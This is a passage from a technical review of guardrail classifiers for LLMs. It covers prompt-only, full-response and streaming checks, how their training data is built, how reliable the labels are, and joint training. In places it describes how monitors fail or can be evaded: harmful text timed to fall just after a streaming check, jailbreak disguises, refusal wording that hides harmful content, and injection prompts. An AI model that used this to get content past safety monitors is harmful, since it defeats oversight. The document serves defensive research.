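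Before fine-tuning, WildGuard scored 0.041 on the prompt alone and 0.615 with the response, while Llama Guard scored 0.037 and 0.252. Their developers had trained both guardrails to judge requests by the prompt label, so it is unsurprising that neither could predict from the prompt how these seven models would answer. The low prompt-only scores do not mean that either guardrail is poor at recognising harmful requests.

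When the team removed the response but kept the threshold that worked best on complete responses, Llama Guard flagged almost every pair, with high recall and precision near zero. Precision was still only 0.07 with a new threshold chosen for prompts. An operator who fine-tuned a shared model on complete exchanges and then ran it before generation could block nearly all users.

### How far the results can be trusted

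The malicious label has two meanings. According to Mishra and colleagues' counts for each source, 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts (84%) come from the two injection datasets. An injection might tell a chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a poem, and the response would be harmless even if the chatbot obeyed. Such cases inflate the disagreement between prompt and response labels. The team acknowledges the two meanings but does not report results separately for each.

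But injections can't explain the whole gap. The 520 AdvBench prompts, which are harmful requests, account for about 3,640 pairs. Even if all 1,535 harmful answers had come from those prompts, at least 57% of the answers to them would still have been safe.

The classifier comparison may understate how much prompts reveal. The team never trained a classifier on prompts alone, so the prompt-only scores come from classifiers that normally see the response too. A classifier trained only on prompts might score higher. The classifiers also had no information about which model would answer, so with only the prompt they had to give all seven exchanges the same score. An operator who runs one known system could train a forecaster on that system's past answers, which would be a fairer test of how much the prompt can reveal.

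Gemini labelled both the training and the test pairs, so a fine-tuned classifier could score higher by learning Gemini's labelling patterns. Gemini's labels matched those of the two human annotators on 95% and 93% of the audited pairs, but one annotator marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other only 103. A stricter or looser definition of harm would change the scores by an unknown amount.

The largest of the seven models has 27 billion parameters, and the team tested no frontier system. If a larger model refused more consistently, its response would be in doubt on fewer prompts. Attackers would also put more effort into disguising their requests, which could make the prompt less informative. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

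Even so, the response probably adds something, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The best scores in each column, 0.510 and 0.885, are probably a better rough guide to it than Llama Guard's two scores.

### Reading the answer as it is written

Besides checking the prompt alone or the complete response, a guardrail model can read the response as the main model writes it and stop the generation if the text turns harmful.

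Mishra and colleagues gave their fine-tuned classifiers the opening of each response, in steps of 10% of its length. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the complete response. For four of the five, most of the gain came in the first 10%. Llama Guard's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 at 30%. A live system can't schedule a check at exactly 30%, because the length of an answer isn't known until it is finished. The team also didn't run a monitor that stops answers, so they have no count of the harmless answers one would have cut off.

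Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give a formula that covers the whole range from prompt to finished answer. Slightly simplified, the value of a partial answer is

V(p, r₁…r_k) = average harm of the completed answers that could follow

where p is the prompt and r₁…r_k are the first k tokens of the response. With no tokens written, V is the prompt-only forecast. If harm is scored as 0 or 1 and the continuations come from the deployed system, that forecast is q. As the system writes, V moves up or down, and at the end it equals the judgement of the finished response. In the team's example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but V is high because most continuations would.

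Their model, StreamGuard, learns to estimate V. For each opening in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored the completed answers, and their average score became the training target. The estimate therefore depends on which models write the continuations. When the team used continuations from a single small Qwen model, the share of harmful answers that StreamGuard caught in time fell from 92.6% to 85.9%. With a single small Llama model, it was 93.8%. Reading part of the answer reduces the dependence on a particular system but does not remove it.

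#### Qwen3Guard-Stream

Qwen3Guard-Stream has a narrower target than StreamGuard. It estimates whether the answer has already become unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers created the training labels in these steps:

1. They cut each unsafe answer off after every token and had several language models write continuations.
2. They marked a cut-off point as risky if at least 85% of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial.
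3. A large language model then judged the text up to that point without guessing what came next. This step guards against blaming a harmless word for the harm that models tend to write after it.
4. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary. Every token from there on received the unsafe or controversial label, and every earlier one counted as safe.

Qwen3Guard-Stream also uses the same main network to check prompts and responses, but each check has its own classification head, a small set of additional weights that turns the network's output into a verdict. The prompt head gives its verdict at the last token of the prompt, while the response head gives one at every token of the response. The model raises an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the response.

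Working with partial text somewhat reduces the streaming version's accuracy. At 8 billion parameters, its average F1 on English responses was 81.1, compared with 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, which reads complete answers. On prompts, which both versions see in full, the scores were 88.3 and 90.0, so the missing text may not explain all of the difference on responses.

Qwen3Guard-Stream processes each token of an answer once. Qwen3Guard-Gen would process almost 17,000 tokens of answer text if it rechecked a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens, rereading it from the start each time. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the streaming guardrails they tested, less than even a small Llama model took to generate its next token.

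In nearly 86% of 813 unsafe answers, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged was in the sentence where human annotators had placed the start of the harm. Kavumba and colleagues note that the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the examples. A monitor that immediately flagged every answer would therefore score about 91%. The test provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, and its result is meaningful only alongside a low false positive rate. On harmless answers from XSTest, Qwen3Guard-Stream's false positive rate was 4.6% in strict mode.

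Unsafe content is harder to detect in answers that include the main model's reasoning. When the text began with reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

#### The streaming content monitor

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a streaming monitor and trained it on a different dataset, FineHarm, which has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. The monitor learns from these word labels and from a label for the whole response. It stops a response once it has counted k harmful tokens.

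The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers) of 97.5 after reading an average of 18% of each response. It caught about half of the harmful answers in the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% in the first 30%. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

These scores are unlikely to carry over to ordinary traffic. About 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful, and all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful ones follow a harmful prompt. The monitor also receives the prompt, so some of its early alarms probably depend as much on the prompt as on the first words of the response.

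Li and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers, which are trained on complete responses, on unfinished ones. A classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 92.8 to 78.6 in macro F1 and wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless answers. Mishra and colleagues found that such classifiers keep most of their accuracy on the first third of a response, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they scored each opening separately, while Li and colleagues checked after every token and let alarms accumulate, which gave the classifier more chances to raise an alarm.

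Frequent checking wrongly flags more harmless answers because, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes for streaming monitors generally, an answer counts as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer and the errors were independent, 20 checks would flag about 18% of harmless answers. Real errors on the same answer are related, so the total is usually lower, but a threshold that suits one final check can be far too low for 20.

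According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guardrails block sensitive but harmless answers and weaken under jailbreak attacks because they cannot see the text still to come. Keeping track of earlier tokens may help. In *PGuard* (2026), a monitor that modelled the sequence of tokens detected harmful responses better than one that classified each position independently.

#### Checking by the sentence

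In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check answers after each sentence instead of each token. They ran several guardrail models on growing portions of the same answers and recorded how soon each model caught the harmful ones. The results below are for WildGuardTest, the test set published with WildGuard. A false positive is a harmless answer that the model flagged at any point.

| Model | Caught by 1st sentence | Caught by 6th sentence | False positives |
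|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 33.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 64.1% | 79.6% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | 65.5% | 78.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9% | 69.7% | 14.8% |
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream was much slower here than its developers' test suggests. On Safe-RLHF, another dataset in the same comparison, it caught 76.5% of harmful answers by the first sentence, but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. How early a monitor can decide evidently depends heavily on the kind of answer.

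The models built for complete responses caught more of the WildGuardTest answers early but raised more false alarms. False alarms were a far worse problem on the team's own StreamSafe dataset, which includes reasoning text. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen each flagged about 45% of its harmless answers at some point, against 12.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. SentGuard did best on most measures, but it had an advantage because its developers trained it for this way of checking.

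Yu and colleagues also describe a way to keep unchecked text from the user. The server holds each sentence in a buffer while the guardrail model checks it and the main model writes the next one, and the user sees the sentence only after it passes. This delays the start of the answer by about the time it takes to write and check the first sentence.

### The case for checking the prompt

A prompt check can stop a request before the main model writes anything, which saves all the compute needed to generate an answer. A monitor that stops an answer 18% of the way through saves most of the writing, but the operator still has to generate the opening and monitor every harmless answer to the end.

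Blocking the prompt also prevents any harmful text from being shown, while a monitor that releases tokens immediately may act too late. Holding tokens in a buffer helps only if the monitor recognises the harmful text when it arrives, and attackers can try to make that text appear later in the response. In an example from Li and colleagues, an answer first explains that poaching is illegal, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide. Their monitor caught the change, but Mishra and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew when the checks ran could place the harmful text just after one.

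The main objection to prompt checks is that they deprive users of safe answers. Mishra and colleagues emphasize this loss, but their response label does not separate refusals from helpful answers. A user loses a useful answer when the operator blocks a harmless question that looks like an injection, but loses little when the operator blocks a request for help with a crime that the model would have refused anyway.

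Dataset builders seem to disagree about how to treat such cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that datasets differ more in their policies for prompts than in their policies for responses. It suggests that some builders let borderline prompts pass because they expect a safe answer, while others label them unsafe to stop the risk before the model answers. A team that takes the second view is being consistent when it blocks a prompt, even if its own system would have refused it.

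Let H be the loss from a harmful answer and B the loss from blocking a safe one, and assume no later check would catch the harmful answer. Blocking the prompt then has the lower expected loss when q, the probability that the answer would be harmful, is greater than B / (B + H). In the corpus of seven models, blocking every prompt with a malicious label would stop about 14 safe answers for each harmful one, so it would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were more than 14 times as bad as a blocked safe one. That is much easier to believe of instructions for a weapon than of a chatbot that drops its assigned persona. Mishra and colleagues therefore suggest that an operator who monitors answers could keep prompt blocking for the most severe categories.

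## How do prompts and responses differ as training data?

A guardrail model has more evidence when it checks a response than when it checks a prompt, but it can only use that evidence if its training data includes enough harmful answers. Harmful requests are fairly easy to collect, because chatbot users write them and researchers can pay people to write more. Harmful answers are scarcer because most systems decline these requests. Developers therefore build the prompt and response halves of a training set differently, and each half has its own flaws.

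### What the two kinds of text look like

Prompts and responses cover much the same subjects. In the dataset that Inan and colleagues built for Llama Guard, criminal planning accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts and 58% of the unsafe responses. The other categories also have similar shares, as expected, since every response answers one of the prompts.

Prompts and responses are harmful for different reasons. Under the policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a prompt is harmful if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, while a response is harmful if it delivers harmful information or advice. A response can also be harmful because of what it leaves out. A classifier trained only on prompts can't learn, for example, the rule in Llama Guard's guidelines that when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any answer that doesn't link to health resources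 is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive.

Attempts to override a system's instructions appear in prompts, so Qwen3Guard's jailbreak category applies only to input. Rao and colleagues created many such prompts for WildGuardTrain, WildGuard's training set. They had GPT-4 identify jailbreak tactics in real chats, then combined those tactics to disguise plainly worded requests. They disguised roughly 15,800 harmful requests and about as many harmless ones, so a model trained on them can't treat the disguise itself as proof of harm.

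Disguised prompts can be much longer than their answers. In one WildGuardTrain example, a user asks in about 140 words for help with a mystery novel, and the reply is a one-sentence refusal. But in an example from *Aegis2.0*, a one-line question about posting a bomb gets a long, rambling paragraph. Answers from newer models may also include the model's reasoning, which the Qwen team describes as often informal, unstructured and lengthy.

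### How developers build the training sets

Inan and colleagues took the prompts for Llama Guard's dataset from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had an internal version of Llama write the responses. Meta's in-house red team (specialists who test systems by attacking them) then labeled the prompt and the response in each of the 13,997 pairs as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on about three quarters of these labeled pairs.

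WildGuardTrain is larger and less evenly split. Its 86,759 items consist of 48,783 prompts without a response and 37,976 prompt-response pairs. The table combines the counts Rao and colleagues give for each source.

| Source | Prompts alone | Prompt-response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, direct requests | 13,537 | 17,986 |
| Synthetic, disguised requests | 22,700 | 17,656 |
| Synthetic, chosen for hard-to-classify answers | 1,167 | 2,334 |
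| Real users' chats | 1,888 | 0 |
| Written by annotators | 9,491 | 0 |

All the prompt-response pairs are synthetic. The prompts from real users and annotators have no responses, so WildGuard learned to check responses entirely from answers that the team had models write for the dataset. For prompts without a response, the correct output for both response questions is "N/A".

Even a small amount of real text in the training data can improve a guardrail model. Leaving out the 1,888 prompts from real users when training WildGuard lowered its F1 on ToxicChat, a test set of real users' messages, from 70.8 to 60.5. The training data had no real responses, so their effect could not be tested the same way.

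The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a set of more than 1.19 million samples, 41.2% prompts and 58.8% responses. The team wrote a few prompts for each category of harm and used language models to produce more. To stop the classifier from relying on sentence structure, they paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". They also translated the data into 15 more languages.

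*DT-Guard* (2026) starts with 949,050 prompt samples and 969,515 response samples. Filtering and balancing leave 450,437 prompt samples (47%) and 361,460 response samples (37%), so a nearly even pool can still produce a training set with more prompts than responses.

### Why developers have to manufacture harmful answers

Of the answers that Mishra and colleagues collected from ordinary models, 3.66% were harmful. At that rate, a team would have to generate and label about 228,000 answers to match the at least 8,341 harmful ones in WildGuardTrain.

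Training on the natural mix is also difficult. Mishra and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did not work well with so few harmful pairs. For four of their five classifiers, they chose a training method that corrects for the imbalance, such as repeating the harmful pairs or giving them more weight. These methods make better use of existing harmful answers but don't add new kinds of harmful answers.

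Most developers instead use models that are more likely to comply. The Qwen team used base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. The *Aegis2.0* team took its responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests.

Rao and colleagues used eight models, including three from the Dolphin family, whose developer tuned them to refuse less. They sent each prompt with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse, and kept matching answers of both kinds. GPT-4 wrote many of the harder examples, but the team used the other models for the harmful answers in one group of these because GPT-4 was too good at recognising harm and refusing.

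#### What this does to realism

Synthetic answers give the classifier enough examples of harm, but they may not resemble the harmful answers it checks in use. Most of the models that wrote WildGuardTrain's answers have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. A guardrail model trained on their answers may have to check a far more capable system, whose harmful answers would probably be more fluent and accurate.

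Some of the responses are also incoherent or don't fit the request. *Aegis2.0* did not check whether its responses made sense, because its main aim was a balance of safe and unsafe ones. In its bomb example, the response first questions whether the user is joking and then gives muddled suggestions. In the WildGuardTrain example about the mystery novel, the response declines to provide a link to a violent film, though the user never asked for one. A classifier can learn to recognise such responses without learning much about how a good model fails.

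If one model writes most of the harmful answers and another writes most of the refusals, a classifier could learn to tell the two models apart and use that as a clue. Rao and colleagues reduced this risk by asking the same group of models for both kinds of answer. In Aegis2.0, though, Mistral-7B-v0.1 wrote all the original responses, and Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote all the refusals that the team added later. The team lists relying on a single model for the original responses as a limitation.

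Prompts have a milder version of the same problem. Most of WildGuardTrain's prompts are also synthetic, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they may not match what people write. But a developer can add real prompts without waiting for a system to fail, whereas realistic harmful responses have to come from a system that produces them.

### How reliable the labels are

WildGuardTest's annotators agreed only moderately on harm, but more closely on refusal. GPT-4 labelled the synthetic pairs in the training data, and Rao and colleagues compared its labels with the majority vote of human annotators on 500 items.

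| | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4's agreement with people | 92% | 82% | 95% |

Refusal is the easiest to label, probably because it depends only on whether the answer declines the request, while harm also depends on what the policy prohibits. Response harm has the lowest agreement by both measures.

Rao and colleagues conclude from the audit that GPT-4's labels are high quality. That seems too generous for response harm, because the percentages do not correct for chance. About 78% of the answers in the final training pairs appear to be harmless. If the 500 audited items had a similar balance, a labeller that called every answer harmless would have agreed with people about 78% of the time, only slightly less than GPT-4 did.

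Annotators may agree more when the question is narrower. Mishra and colleagues asked two people whether each response complied with a malicious intent, and the two agreed on 92.6% of 1,050 pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. This kappa is higher than the 0.50 for WildGuardTest, but the two studies used different texts and slightly different statistics, so the wording of the question may not explain the difference.

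#### Doubts about the prompt labels

Prompt labels look more reliable in Rao and colleagues' audit, but a later check found more disagreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compares new human labels with the original ones for prompts from WildGuardMix, the combined WildGuard training and test data. The new and original labels agreed on 72.5% of prompts. Annotators changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for disguised prompts (18.7%) than for direct ones (7.0%).

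It isn't clear why this figure is so much lower than the 92% in the earlier audit. The annotators chose among four grades, which the researchers then reduced to safe or harmful, and the prompts may have been harder. Still, many of the changes concern the disguised requests that are most important for a prompt check to detect.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to label the prompts from real users and did not audit the results. The same service had an F1 of only 12.1 on the prompts in WildGuardTest, so these labels may be among the least reliable in the training set, even though the prompts are the most realistic.

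Such errors can carry over to later models. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on WildGuardTrain's safety and refusal labels unchanged. Software assigned most of those labels and people checked only a sample, though Zaratiana and colleagues call them human-annotated.

#### One label cannot serve both texts

*Aegis2.0* had its 12 annotators label whole conversations, partly to keep the work manageable. Each item received at least three annotations, and agreement was about 74%. For unsafe conversations, three language models then voted on whether the response was harmful.

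The team also trained a model that used the conversation labels for the responses. Its F1 for responses on WildGuardTest fell from about 0.75 to 0.51, while its F1 for prompts fell only from about 0.82 to 0.79. The drop for responses is large because conversation labels count refusals of harmful requests as unsafe.

The voting models did better, but their labels are not independent of earlier datasets. The team chose the models and their instructions based on how closely their results matched WildGuard's classifications on 2,000 examples. Since WildGuard was trained on labels from GPT-4, some of GPT-4's mistakes could have carried over into Aegis2.0.

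### When refusals always count as harmless

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited the responses to harmful prompts in two training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, a family of guardrail models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
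| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled harmless. A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right on 89% of the answers in WildGuardMix and 93% of those in GR-Train. A guardrail model could therefore do well in training on such data without judging the content of an answer. It can learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety and miss harmful content that appears alongside it.

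The imbalance results partly from a sensible decision by Rao and colleagues to pair each prompt with both a refusal and a compliant answer. If all the answers to harmful prompts were harmful, a classifier could ignore the answer and judge by the prompt. The pairing prevented this by making the response label harder to predict from the prompt, but it also made the label very easy to predict from whether the answer was a refusal.

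The labelling rules also contribute. Under WildGuard's annotation guidelines, an answer that voices a refusal but fulfils the request counts as compliance. When the team uses GPT-4 as a classifier, its instruction limits the harm question to answers that are not refusals. If the team used the same instruction to label the training data, GPT-4 could not have marked a refusal as harmful. Feng and colleagues counted labels, so despite the zero in the table, some of the 8,341 harmful compliant answers may contain refusal language. The test results suggest that too few of them do.

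#### The contrast with Aegis2.0

*Aegis2.0* initially had the opposite problem, too few refusals in its dataset, because Mistral-7B-v0.1 complied so often. To add more, it used Gemma-2-27B to generate 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts. Some are direct refusals, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation to a safer topic.

Feng and colleagues measured how often the weakness made a guardrail model pass a harmful answer it otherwise caught. On WildGuardTest, the three models trained on the two audited datasets did this for between 16% and 38% of all harmful answers. Two models trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it did so for about 5%, close to the rate in a control test without refusal language.

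Greater variety in the safe answers is a plausible explanation, since a model trained on many kinds of safe answer is less likely to rely on one kind of wording. But the 5,200 additions are all labelled safe, so they do not include the missing examples of harmful answers that contain refusal language. The models also differ in their underlying language models and the rest of their training data. A better test would train the same model with and without the additions and compare the failure rates.

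The additions had mixed effects on ordinary accuracy. In the main configuration, they raised the response F1 of the Aegis2.0 team's model from 0.847 to 0.883 on XSTest but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuardTest. A developer who tested only on WildGuardTest might have left the additions out.

#### Repairing a trained model

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven existing guardrail models without retraining them. They identified the internal components most involved in the error and permanently switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they could switch off, depending on the model. The mean failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39% to 3.44%.

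The repair barely reduced accuracy on ordinary responses. The mean F1 for response harm fell from 75.3 to 75.0, while recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. The models still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. The failure rate also fell from 20.35% to 4.14% on the Aegis2.0 test set, although the team had used only WildGuardMix examples to find the components.

However, the results were uneven, and the smallest GuardReasoner model still failed on 11.7% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest after the repair. Adding the missing kind of example to the training data might work better, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

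### Which problems come from sharing

A model that only checked responses would still have most of the response-side problems described here. It would need the same manufactured answers and learn from the same uncertain labels. Its training data would also contain the same link between refusals and the harmless label, because that link is entirely within the response data. A model that only checked prompts would still learn from the doubtful labels on disguised requests.

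Feng and colleagues' results offer some support for this view of the refusal problem. When the five models that give a separate verdict on refusal wrongly changed their harm verdict to harmless, their refusal verdict changed too in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. If the cause were a shared model confusing its refusal task with its harm task, both verdicts should usually change together. Llama Guard 3 has the same weakness, although it has no refusal output. But all the models in the study can check both prompts and responses, so the results can't rule out that using one model for both makes the problem worse.

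Training one model on both prompts and responses adds a problem of balance. WildGuard's training data contains 86,759 prompt labels, about 53% of them harmful, and 37,976 response labels, at least 22% of them harmful. The same weights have to fit both sets. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more lenient on borderline cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* later describes a model trained with extra safe examples as the stricter one, so the direction of the effect is uncertain, but the balance evidently matters. Adding harmless responses to a shared model's training data might therefore change how it judges prompts, although the role instruction in the input may limit the effect.

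Labeling whole conversations causes the most trouble in a shared dataset, because a team building one dataset for both checks may be tempted to label this way to save money. A team collecting data only for a response check would have little reason to do so. Labeling the prompt and the response separately, as Inan and colleagues did, solves the problem and works equally well for a shared model.

Repairing a guardrail model by switching off components is riskier when the same weights check both prompts and responses, because the repair could also weaken the prompt check. Feng and colleagues tested their repaired models on response harm and refusal but report no results for prompt harm.

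## Does training on both tasks make the model better or worse?

In joint training, a developer fits one set of weights to prompt labels and response labels at the same time. One can reasonably argue that this would help both checks or that it would weaken both.

The two checks need some of the same knowledge. A model that recognises instructions for making a weapon can use that ability to check both a request for them and a response that contains them. Joint training also gives the response check some exposure to prompt data, which is more plentiful and varied than response data.

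On the other hand, the two tasks may interfere with each other. The response "I can't help you get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi" is harmless, but it uses almost the same words as the harmful request. A model with few parameters might learn a compromise between the tasks that makes it worse at telling safe from unsafe text in both checks.

The mathematics allows either outcome. Let θ be the shared weights, L_p the error on prompt labels and L_r the error on response labels. Joint training minimises their sum:

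L(θ) = L_p(θ) + L_r(θ)

Training changes the weights in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. A step of size η that follows only the prompt error changes the response error by about

−η ∇L_p · ∇L_r

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on prompts also reduces the error on responses. If they point in opposing directions, training on prompts increases that error.

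Interference between tasks is a familiar problem in fine-tuning. *LoRI* (2025), a method for training LoRA adapters on several tasks, limits it by letting each task change only a tenth of the entries in one of the adapter's matrices. The entries used by any two tasks then overlap by about 1%. But LoRI is for language models in general, and it doesn't show whether prompt and response checks interfere with each other.

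### WildGuard's comparison

Few teams have trained joint and single-task models on the same data, but Rao and colleagues did so in 2024. They trained WildGuard on prompt harm, response harm and refusal together, then trained a separate model for each task, with an instruction covering only that task. The table gives the F1 scores from the main text of their paper.

| Task and test set | Joint | Single-task |
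|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public sets | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Response harm, public sets | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Response harm, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Joint training raised response F1 by six points on the public sets and changed no other score by more than 1.3 points. Rao and colleagues write that the joint model did better on everything except refusal on XSTest, but their table also shows the prompt-only model slightly ahead on WildGuardTest.

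The paper's appendix gives different scores for the prompt-only model, 87.0 on the public sets and 88.2 on WildGuardTest. These reverse both prompt results, with the jointly trained model scoring 0.9 points lower on the public sets and 0.7 points higher on WildGuardTest.

The appendix is probably right, because its 87.0 is the correct average of the five public scores listed beside it. On WildGuardTest, the prompt-only model scored lower than the joint model on both disguised prompts (84.2 against 85.5) and direct ones (91.6 against 91.7), so it probably didn't score higher overall.

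Joint training changed the prompt check's score by less than a point with either set of figures, and differences that small may be due to chance. Rao and colleagues also trained joint models from five other base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The six joint models' averages on public prompt sets ranged from 85.9 to 87.0, so the choice of base model mattered about as much as joint training did.

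### Where the response gain came from

The prompt comparison is fairer than the response comparison. Every item in WildGuardTrain has a prompt label, but more than half have no response, so a response-only model can't use them. The joint model therefore had more usable data than the response-only model, as well as an extra task.

Another experiment by Rao and colleagues helps separate the two. They trained a joint model without the 9,491 prompts written by annotators, none of which has a response. It averaged 76.4 on the public response sets, the same as the response-only model. The appendix shows that the two models also scored similarly on each test set.

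| Response test set | Joint | Joint, without annotators' prompts | Response-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| BeaverTails | 84.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| XSTest | 94.7 | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Public average | 82.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.7 | 74.8 |

The joint model in the middle column still learned from over 39,000 prompts without responses, and from the prompt and refusal labels on every pair. Yet it was no better at judging responses than a model trained only on that task. The six-point gain seems to come from one particular group of prompts rather than from training on both tasks in itself. This is an inference from the scores that Rao and colleagues don't draw themselves.

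The annotators' prompts have no response labels, so they must have helped through the shared weights. In that sense the gain comes from joint training. But a developer with separate models might get the same gain by generating and labelling answers to those prompts, then adding them to the response model's training data. Rao and colleagues did not test this.

Part of the gain may come from test prompts that resemble the training prompts. The annotators' prompts come from two collections that Anthropic published, one of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants and one of attacks on its models. BeaverTails, a set of labelled prompt-response pairs, takes many of its prompts from the first collection, and SafeRLHF uses the same prompts as BeaverTails. A joint model trained on similar prompts would have an advantage on both datasets.

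XSTest had the largest gain, 12.1 points, which accounts for half of the improvement in the average. Familiar questions don't explain this gain, because XSTest's prompts have a different origin. About 6,000 of the annotators' prompts are ordinary harmless requests, which might have taught the model to raise fewer false alarms on harmless material that looks dangerous. But XSTest has only 78 harmful responses, so a few dozen changed verdicts could produce a gain this large.

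#### A response-only model with other data

MD-Judge is another check on whether response-only training is a handicap. It is a response-only classifier based on Mistral-7B, which is from the same family as WildGuard's base model. Its developers trained it on a different collection of prompt-response pairs. In Rao and colleagues' tests, it averaged 80.9 on the public response sets, 4.5 points above their own response-only model and 1.5 below the joint model. On WildGuardTest, it scored 76.8, compared with 75.4 for the joint model.

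The WildGuardTest results are less one-sided. MD-Judge led 85.0 to 81.5 on responses to direct prompts but trailed 67.7 to 68.4 on responses to disguised ones. WildGuard's training data includes many disguised prompts, which may have helped it on the second group. MD-Judge's developers have not released their training data, so nobody can tell how much of its accuracy comes from specialising. Still, a response-only model can clearly do much better than 76.4 on the public sets.

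### Joint training across policies

*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares joint and single-task guardrails on a larger scale. Its tasks are mostly different policies, such as blocking toxic language, prompt injections or requests for tax advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompt and response checks.

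The single-task models, called TaskGuard, each learned one policy from up to 5,000 examples. The joint model, MultiTaskGuard, first trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies. Each input included a description of the policy to apply. The team then fine-tuned MultiTaskGuard on fewer than 1,000 examples for a given task.

On seven public datasets, MultiTaskGuard raised average F1 from 82.0 to 90.5 with synthetic fine-tuning data and from 84.2 to 90.3 with real data. On BeaverTails, F1 fell from 77.8 to 76.2 with synthetic data. With a different base model and the same kind of data, it rose by more than six points, so the drop is probably not a general effect of combining tasks.

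O'Neill and colleagues also tested both models on four policies of their own.

| Policy | TaskGuard | MultiTaskGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe discussions | 87.70 | 91.07 |
| Financial advice | 86.15 | 90.81 |
| Tax advice | 82.50 | 85.00 |
| Prompt injection | 88.30 | 87.30 |

Joint training helped with three of the policies but slightly hurt the detection of prompt injections. Those three policies concern the subject of a text, while an injection can be about any subject, so what the model learns from the other policies may be less useful for detecting injections.

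These comparisons have a worse confound than WildGuard's. MultiTaskGuard trained on a million examples that the TaskGuard models never saw, so its advantage could come from the additional data, the additional tasks or both. It did need only about one pass through the fine-tuning data, compared with eight for TaskGuard, and was nearly as accurate without fine-tuning, so what it had learned from other policies evidently carried over to new ones. A TaskGuard model pretrained on a million examples of its own policy would have been a better comparison.

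The model fusion in the paper's title combines the two kinds of model after training. A search program tries different weighted averages of their parameters and keeps the one with the best F1 on held-out data. Fusion raised the average score on the team's four policies from 88.5 to 89.5 and the prompt injection score to 88.62, slightly above the specialist's. But the search runs separately for each policy, so an operator could end up with several merged models and lose the memory saving.

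### Gains on responses, losses on prompts

Changing a shared model can help one check and hurt the other, even when the training data stays the same. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images and gives a harm score without writing any reasoning. Na trained it on the same 123,093 examples as GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning first. The table gives their F1 scores.

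| Test material | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Responses, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
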